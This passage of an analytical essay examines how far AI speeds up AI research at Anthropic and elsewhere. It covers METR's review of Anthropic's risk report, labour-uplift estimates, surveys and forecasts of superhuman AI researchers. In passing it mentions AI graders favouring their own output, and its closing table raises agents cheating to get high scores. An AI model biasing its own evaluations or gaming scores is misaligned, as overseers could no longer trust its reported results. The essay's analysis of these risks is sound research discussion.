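Anthropic's public estimates of its own speed have mostly been lower than METR's. In April it said AI's contribution was well short of doubling the pace of progress. In August it said AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, but it was less confident of this because its tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026). In the private version of the August report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

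*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

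Anthropic's public estimate was lower than the outside one, although sceptics often suspect AI companies of exaggerating to attract investors. The estimate may have been lower partly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which it defines as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, when AI is plausibly the cause. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it might "imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

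Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research work in August, up from under 1% in February, is harder to interpret. Claude models did the rating, and in Epoch AI's tests, AI models have preferred their own output to better human work. A constant bias would inflate the 26%, but it couldn't by itself produce such a steep rise. The larger problem is that the percentage counts tasks and doesn't measure how much each one contributed. If people kept the most valuable tasks, Claude might lead a quarter of the tasks but account for far less than a quarter of the progress.

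Anthropic's test results improved just as steeply. By May, Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's least-specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. On a recurring test of how much each model can speed up some training code, the gain rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. That speedup is useful to an engineer who needs the code, but it doesn't make research 52 times faster. Test results can also overstate the value of the work. METR's *Notes* describe a study from March in which software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

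The available figures for OpenAI cover how much work its agents do and which tasks researchers give them. They don't show how much faster the company's models are improving.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that doubled progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. She estimates in four steps that the labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies what researchers get done in an hour, is about ten.

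She starts by assuming that AI has roughly doubled the overall pace of progress.

Next, she separates the researchers' contribution from that of larger training runs. In her model, a company's capabilities depend on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration. Let *S* be the overall speed-up and *a* the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. Then

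speed-up in algorithms = 1 + (*S* − 1) ÷ *a*

When progress doubles, this gives a factor of 3 if algorithms supplied half of earlier progress, and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The third step accounts for the compute researchers need to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

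Finally, Cotra allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the company needs more and more labour to keep up the new pace. She thinks the uplift may have to be about tenfold after several months at that pace.

The result depends heavily on the first two steps. The table uses her method, leaving out the final adjustment.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Labour uplift if algorithms supplied half of earlier progress | Labour uplift if they supplied two-thirds |
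|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 25 | 16 |

Crediting AI with only 80% of the acceleration changes the 2 to 1.7, which lowers the uplift by about a third. The speed-ups that would not have surprised METR correspond to uplifts from about 2 to 25.

The third step could be wrong in either direction. The company needed less extra labour if compute for experiments has also grown faster than it used to, and more if labour is a poor substitute for compute. Some pessimistic estimates of how well labour can replace compute imply that no amount of labour could more than double the pace of algorithmic progress, which conflicts with Cotra's range. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's acceleration rules out such strong bottlenecks, but thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later.

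Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a researcher thinking, reading and talking ten times faster. Hiring nine more people for each researcher probably couldn't produce the same effect, because ten people can't reason through a difficult problem ten times as fast as one.

### What code output implies

An estimate based on Anthropic's code gives a smaller number. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as they had before AI agents. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated what the eightfold increase would imply for a researcher's total output.

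Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI doesn't help with the other half. In a standard economic model, their output rises by

code output^(share of time spent coding) = 8^½ ≈ 2.8

Kwa's estimate hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions. If code were useful only in fixed proportion to the rest of the research, researchers would have moved their time to whatever was holding them back, and code output could never have more than doubled. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that extra code is useful even without a matching rise in everything else.

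The quality of the code matters more. AI may write more lines to do the same job. Kwa roughly estimates from an earlier experiment that it writes 1.83 times as many, in which case real output rose only about 4.4-fold. The uplift is between 1.84 and 2.08 after also allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code the most. Researchers also write tools they would not have built by hand, and some contribute little. Kwa settled on about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with his analysis.

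Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is lower than Cotra's ten partly because it covers spring, before some of the most capable internal models were available, and leaves out any help with planning, writing or analysis. If AI made that work 1.3 times faster, his basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. But the two methods still leave the labour uplift uncertain by a factor of several.

### Asking the researchers

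In October, Anthropic staff's average estimate was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra notes that this is close to her own result, but it adds little support for that result because staff answered by clicking emoji in informal Slack polls. METR gave the answers limited weight.

A more formal survey in March had found a median of four. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took this to mean that the company would do as well without AI if its staff worked four times as many hours. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a gain that large very unlikely. METR (2026) had similar doubts about another Anthropic survey, which had too few participants and answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

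People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomized trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown no longer applies, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps. A researcher who notices that an agent built an experiment in an hour instead of two days may overlook the time spent reading the results of experiments that weren't worth running.

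METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and found that the method no longer worked. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI. Those who remained were probably those AI helped least, so the results would have understated its benefits. The researchers also couldn't reliably measure how long a task took when a developer was running several agents at once.

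### A trial in which everyone uses AI

METR's November pilot avoids the first problem by giving everyone an AI. Participants tried to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. METR estimated that they worked 1.8 times as fast with the newer model.

This is the gain from one model to the next, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast at this task, those with Fable 5 were 3.6 times as fast as they would have been without AI. Researchers could repeat the comparison for each new generation and multiply the results, without recruiting people willing to work without AI.

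The pilot covered only one task, the kind agents do best. A program can measure how fast a script runs, and METR had already set the goal of making it faster. The same speed-up might not apply to a researcher who has to decide whether the script is worth running.

### The part that people still do

METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers reported early signs that it might soon be able to. For now the speedup comes mostly from people working with AI, so it doesn't refute the claim that a machine able to do all of AI research would be close to general intelligence. No such machine has been tested, and the best agents still draw unsound conclusions from weak experiments.

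A large labour uplift also doesn't show that AI has most of the abilities research needs. By the simplest version of Amdahl's law, a tenfold uplift would mean that the work AI can't speed up used to take at most a tenth of researchers' time. With Kwa's figure of 2.5, that work could have taken up to 40%. But even a tenth of their time could include nearly all the difficult judgment, since planning and choosing hypotheses never took up much of it.

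As long as there is enough compute to run more experiments, faster engineering also reduces the amount of research taste needed for a given amount of progress, even if the AI has no taste at all. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to build, and that they now try far more.

This effect has limits, because a company can't learn from small experiments, however many it runs, whether to spend a year on a new kind of model. If only such choices are left to people, the uplift should level off as AI takes over the rest of the work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. A rising uplift can't settle the question yet either, because if the work that only people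 can do used to take 5% of their time, the uplift could double from tenfold to nearly 20-fold and then stop rising.

Anthropic's index also measures acceleration only on well-specified tasks, and METR warned that the models it tested might not be improving as quickly at messier work. AI may be helping researchers most with the skills that are easiest to score, while the judgment that critics consider essential improves more slowly. Recent models have improved quickly on tasks from Epoch AI's own office work, which is some evidence against this, though none has met the standard for an employee.

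Even if the objection is correct, it is now much less reassuring, because critics can no longer infer from agents' failures at open-ended research that AI will have little effect on timelines until it is nearly general. METR similarly criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. Even a constant doubling of research speed, with people choosing the direction throughout, would halve the time left until general intelligence, provided that AI speeds up work on the missing abilities as much as it has sped up gains on benchmarks.

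## Whether research ability arrives before general ability

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress, gives separate dates for AI that can take over AI research and AI that can do nearly everything else. The group's latest forecasts put the two perhaps only months apart. Such a short gap could mean that the first system builds the second very quickly, as in the single-threshold argument, or that the first already has most of the second's abilities, as the critics say.

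### The three milestones

| Milestone | Informal test | Definition in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Using 5% of the company's compute, it does as much as the human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | An automated coder that also has the research taste of a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the company's best |
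| Top-expert-dominating AI | It is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |

The third milestone is close to general intelligence, but the standard is a little higher because it requires matching the top experts.

A huge number of fast, cheap AI researchers with mediocre judgment might achieve more than a team of brilliant people, and so pass the informal test for a superhuman AI researcher while failing the model's test. The critics' objection applies mainly to the model's test, which requires excellent taste.

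If the three months of preparation can include training new models, a superhuman AI researcher might reach the third milestone by building an AI accountant and an AI lawyer, even if it couldn't do either job itself at the start.

### From research taste to everything else

The model measures progress by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI improves at coding and research taste. The model expresses taste in standard deviations above the median human researcher, with the best researchers at about three. According to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), the model assumes that AI's taste rises by three standard deviations for every year of progress at the 2025 pace. AI would therefore go from the median researcher's level to that of the best in about a year at that pace.

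To reach the third milestone, AI's taste has to improve by a set number of further steps, each as large as the gap between the median researcher and the best. Two steps would take about two more years at the 2025 pace, or about ten weeks if AI researchers made progress ten times as fast.

The model doesn't track skill at law or medicine. It assumes that general ability follows from better research ability, a link the AI Futures Project calls "very rough". So the model's dates can't show whether AI research needs fewer abilities than other work.

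### The forecasts for 2027

The group's forecasts have changed a lot in a year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought such a researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Since a superhuman AI researcher also has to be an automated coder, they must expect an automated coder by then too. They gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

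Several methods contributed to the November forecast.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| The AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match METR's estimate of AI's effect at Anthropic | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much each point on the general-capability index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
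| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on recent figures from one company, Anthropic. If AI speeds up Anthropic's research less than METR thinks, several of the dates would move later.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects partly because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. By one model, doubling the growth in experiment compute would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli also doubts the large labour uplifts that Anthropic's staff report. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, the company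 should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of their colleagues, which implies an uplift of about 1.3. But OpenAI was comparing its newest models with the older GPT-5.2, so this figure leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

The forecasts have also been very sensitive to technical choices. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one setting in the AI Futures Model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The setting determines whether each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier than the one before. Partly for this reason, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers.

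Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a somewhat less than 50% chance that 2027 brings a superhuman AI researcher, meaning an AI that "can narrowly take over AI research". He expects it to quickly build AI that outperforms top experts.

### Two reasons for a short gap

The time from automated AI research to general intelligence, *d*, depends on how much work is left and how fast AI does it. *G* − *R* is the number of years people would need to build the missing abilities. If AI does that work *m* times as fast, then

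*d* = (*G* − *R*) ÷ *m*

If *d* is six months, the first automated researcher may already have been nearly general, so that people would also have needed only six months. Or people might have needed five years, and AI did the work ten times as fast. The critics are right in the first case and the proponents in the second, so we can't tell who is right from a forecast that gives only *d*.

Some proponents expect *m* to be large. A reader replying to Nathan Lambert in Interconnects summarized the reasoning of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario. A company could use a fifth of its compute to run 200,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each thinking 40 times as fast as a person. That would speed up research about 25 times, so ten years of human research would take less than five months. The reader also expected rapid progress but thought the scenario's numbers were somewhat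 aggressive.

The calculation assumes that all the missing work is research that AI can speed up. Tadepalli notes that people with long timelines usually reject this assumption because they think AI will need data from fields outside AI research. METR's report on Anthropic has no evidence on this point. If collecting data from real legal cases and business deals took two of the ten years, and AI couldn't shorten that time, *d* would be about two years and four months even if AI sped up everything else 25-fold.

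This objection weakens premise 1 but supports premise 2, because it implies that AI can be good at research while it still lacks skills in other fields.

The AI Futures Project has allowed for a slow transition. In some of its simulations, the acceleration fades and superintelligence arrives only after more compute becomes available. In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within three years. That forecast covers a larger advance in capability than the one from a superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI.

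### Research ability comes first

The three milestones describe a world in which AI masters AI research before most other expert work. Hinton, Pachocki and their co-authors consider this likely because AI research is digital and often measurable, and companies want to automate it. Kokotajlo adds that AI may be able to do AI research without some of the abilities people use for it.

The AI Futures Project's 2025 post describes two serious weaknesses of current AI: it learns little on the job, and it needs far more data than people do. The post suggests that much larger versions of current systems might automate all or almost all AI research anyway. They could learn from the combined experience of every agent in use, keep enormous files of notes, update their weights regularly, and quickly build practice problems for whatever they were bad at. Once research had sped up, the AIs could fix the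 two weaknesses themselves.

If Kokotajlo is right, premise 2 is true in an important way, because AI research wouldn't require two of the hardest parts of general intelligence. The argument is strongest for work that agents can practise thousands of times and weaker for full-size training runs, because all the agents combined have experience of only a few.

Research ability may arrive before general ability, but the evidence from 2026 fits that order only for scored work and engineering, the parts of research that companies can most easily train AI to do.

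### Both arrive at about the same time

The critics expect AI to reach research ability and general ability together because the hardest skills in AI research, such as judging what the evidence shows, are also the hardest in other expert work. Aschenbrenner's description of the first automated researchers fits this expectation.

The best evidence that general ability arrives before research ability is that agents with different models and scaffolds relied on weak tests. However, a small model learned to predict research results in its own field but did much worse on unfamiliar subjects, which is the best evidence against this order.

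ronbodkin changed the AI Futures Model to see what happens if judgment improves slowly. This version divides research taste into two skills. One is predicting whether an improvement on a small model will hold at full size, which a company can check by training the large model. The other is recognising whether a better score means that the model is actually more useful, which is much harder to check. When both skills improve by three standard deviations a year, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in June 2027. When the second improves by only half a standard deviation a year, it arrives in February 2029.

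The later date shows how much the forecast depends on judgment being as easy to train as scored skills. It isn't evidence that judgment will improve slowly, because the slower rate is an assumption. The slower rate also slows AI research itself, so it would probably delay the superhuman AI researcher too, without necessarily making the gap between the two milestones much longer.

### Most other work comes first

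Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to take over much of the workforce before it can fully take over research, rather than "first automate science, then automate everything else". They think research needs a broader mix of abilities than most jobs. They also argue that AI companies should earn more by automating ordinary work than by automating research. In their Epoch AI essay, they estimate that the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research and development, and that research accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in labour productivity since 1988.

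This is a good reason to expect companies to sell AI for ordinary jobs, but a weaker reason to expect them to neglect their own research. An AI company that automates its research can improve everything it sells, including its products for ordinary work. AI is also still far from automating ordinary office work first, as Epoch AI's tests of everyday tasks showed.

Lambert reaches a similar conclusion from how companies train AI. He argues in Interconnects that the systems furthest above human level, such as AlphaGo, learned in closed worlds with a clear winner, while language models gradually get more reliable at a wide range of tasks. AI research isn't a closed world. In the Tülu 3 project, for example, a small set of examples meant to teach the model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily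 raising a score.

In 2025, part of his case was that AI had failed to make discoveries despite having read so much, but it has since made major discoveries in mathematics. His observation that AI researchers master a field when they focus on it, and seldom by accident, supports the opposite conclusion, because AI companies are now focusing on AI research.

Full general intelligence can hardly arrive before AI can do AI research, because AI research is one of the cognitive tasks it must cover. Erdil and Barnett claim only that research will be among the last jobs AI automates. If they are right, the path described in the single-threshold argument would save little time. But the public would get more warning than if AI reached both thresholds together, because AI would already have replaced people in many ordinary jobs.

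### Drexler's collection of tools

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubts that automating AI research requires any single general machine. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes his alternative, many specialized tools that each take over part of the work and make the others more useful. These tools help produce better AI, which helps make the next tools. For example, researchers used to work out by hand the formulas for adjusting each new kind of network, until programs such as Theano did it for them. Other tools write faster code for AI chips or search for good training settings, often with a tenth of the computation needed to try every combination.

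Drexler regards deciding which tools to use, and in what order, as one more task that AI can take over. "Nothing hinges on the generality of any tool," he writes, because the whole system can be general even if none of its parts is.

AI research involves many abilities, but one machine need not have them all. A company could use one model to predict which experiments will work, another to write code and a third to check the results. A small model has already learned to predict research outcomes, which shows that a specialized tool can supply some research taste.

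But a collection of tools still needs some part that can exercise good judgment. If one tool reports that an experiment failed and another flags a possible bug, that part has to decide which result to trust. Drexler assigns much of this work, including reviewing results, to language models because they can interpret a wide range of requests. His system therefore contains a fairly general part, and people still direct much of the process today.

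Drexler's view also changes what counts as general intelligence. He would call AI "artificial, general, and intelligent" if its automated research could supply a specialized tool whenever somebody needed one. By that standard, a system that built a competent AI lawyer in an afternoon would be general, even if none of its existing tools could do legal work. Splitting the work among tools avoids the need for a general agent, but whether research ability arrives before general ability still depends on how long the missing tools take to build.

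### Three versions of the single-threshold argument

The critics' objection is strongest against the version that requires AI to do all of AI research. In the other two versions, people can still do some of the hardest work, but each version depends on further assumptions.

| Version | What AI has to do | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | All of AI research, including choosing directions and interpreting unclear results | AI can do this well before it can do most other expert work, and can then build the missing abilities quickly, even where they need data from other fields |
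| Large partial speed-up | Most of the work, while people do the rest | Shortages of human judgment and compute don't cancel most of the gain, and research on the missing abilities speeds up too |
| Scored work only | Raise scores that people have chosen | People can measure whatever AI still lacks, improvements to small models also work in large ones, and agents can't get high scores by cheating |
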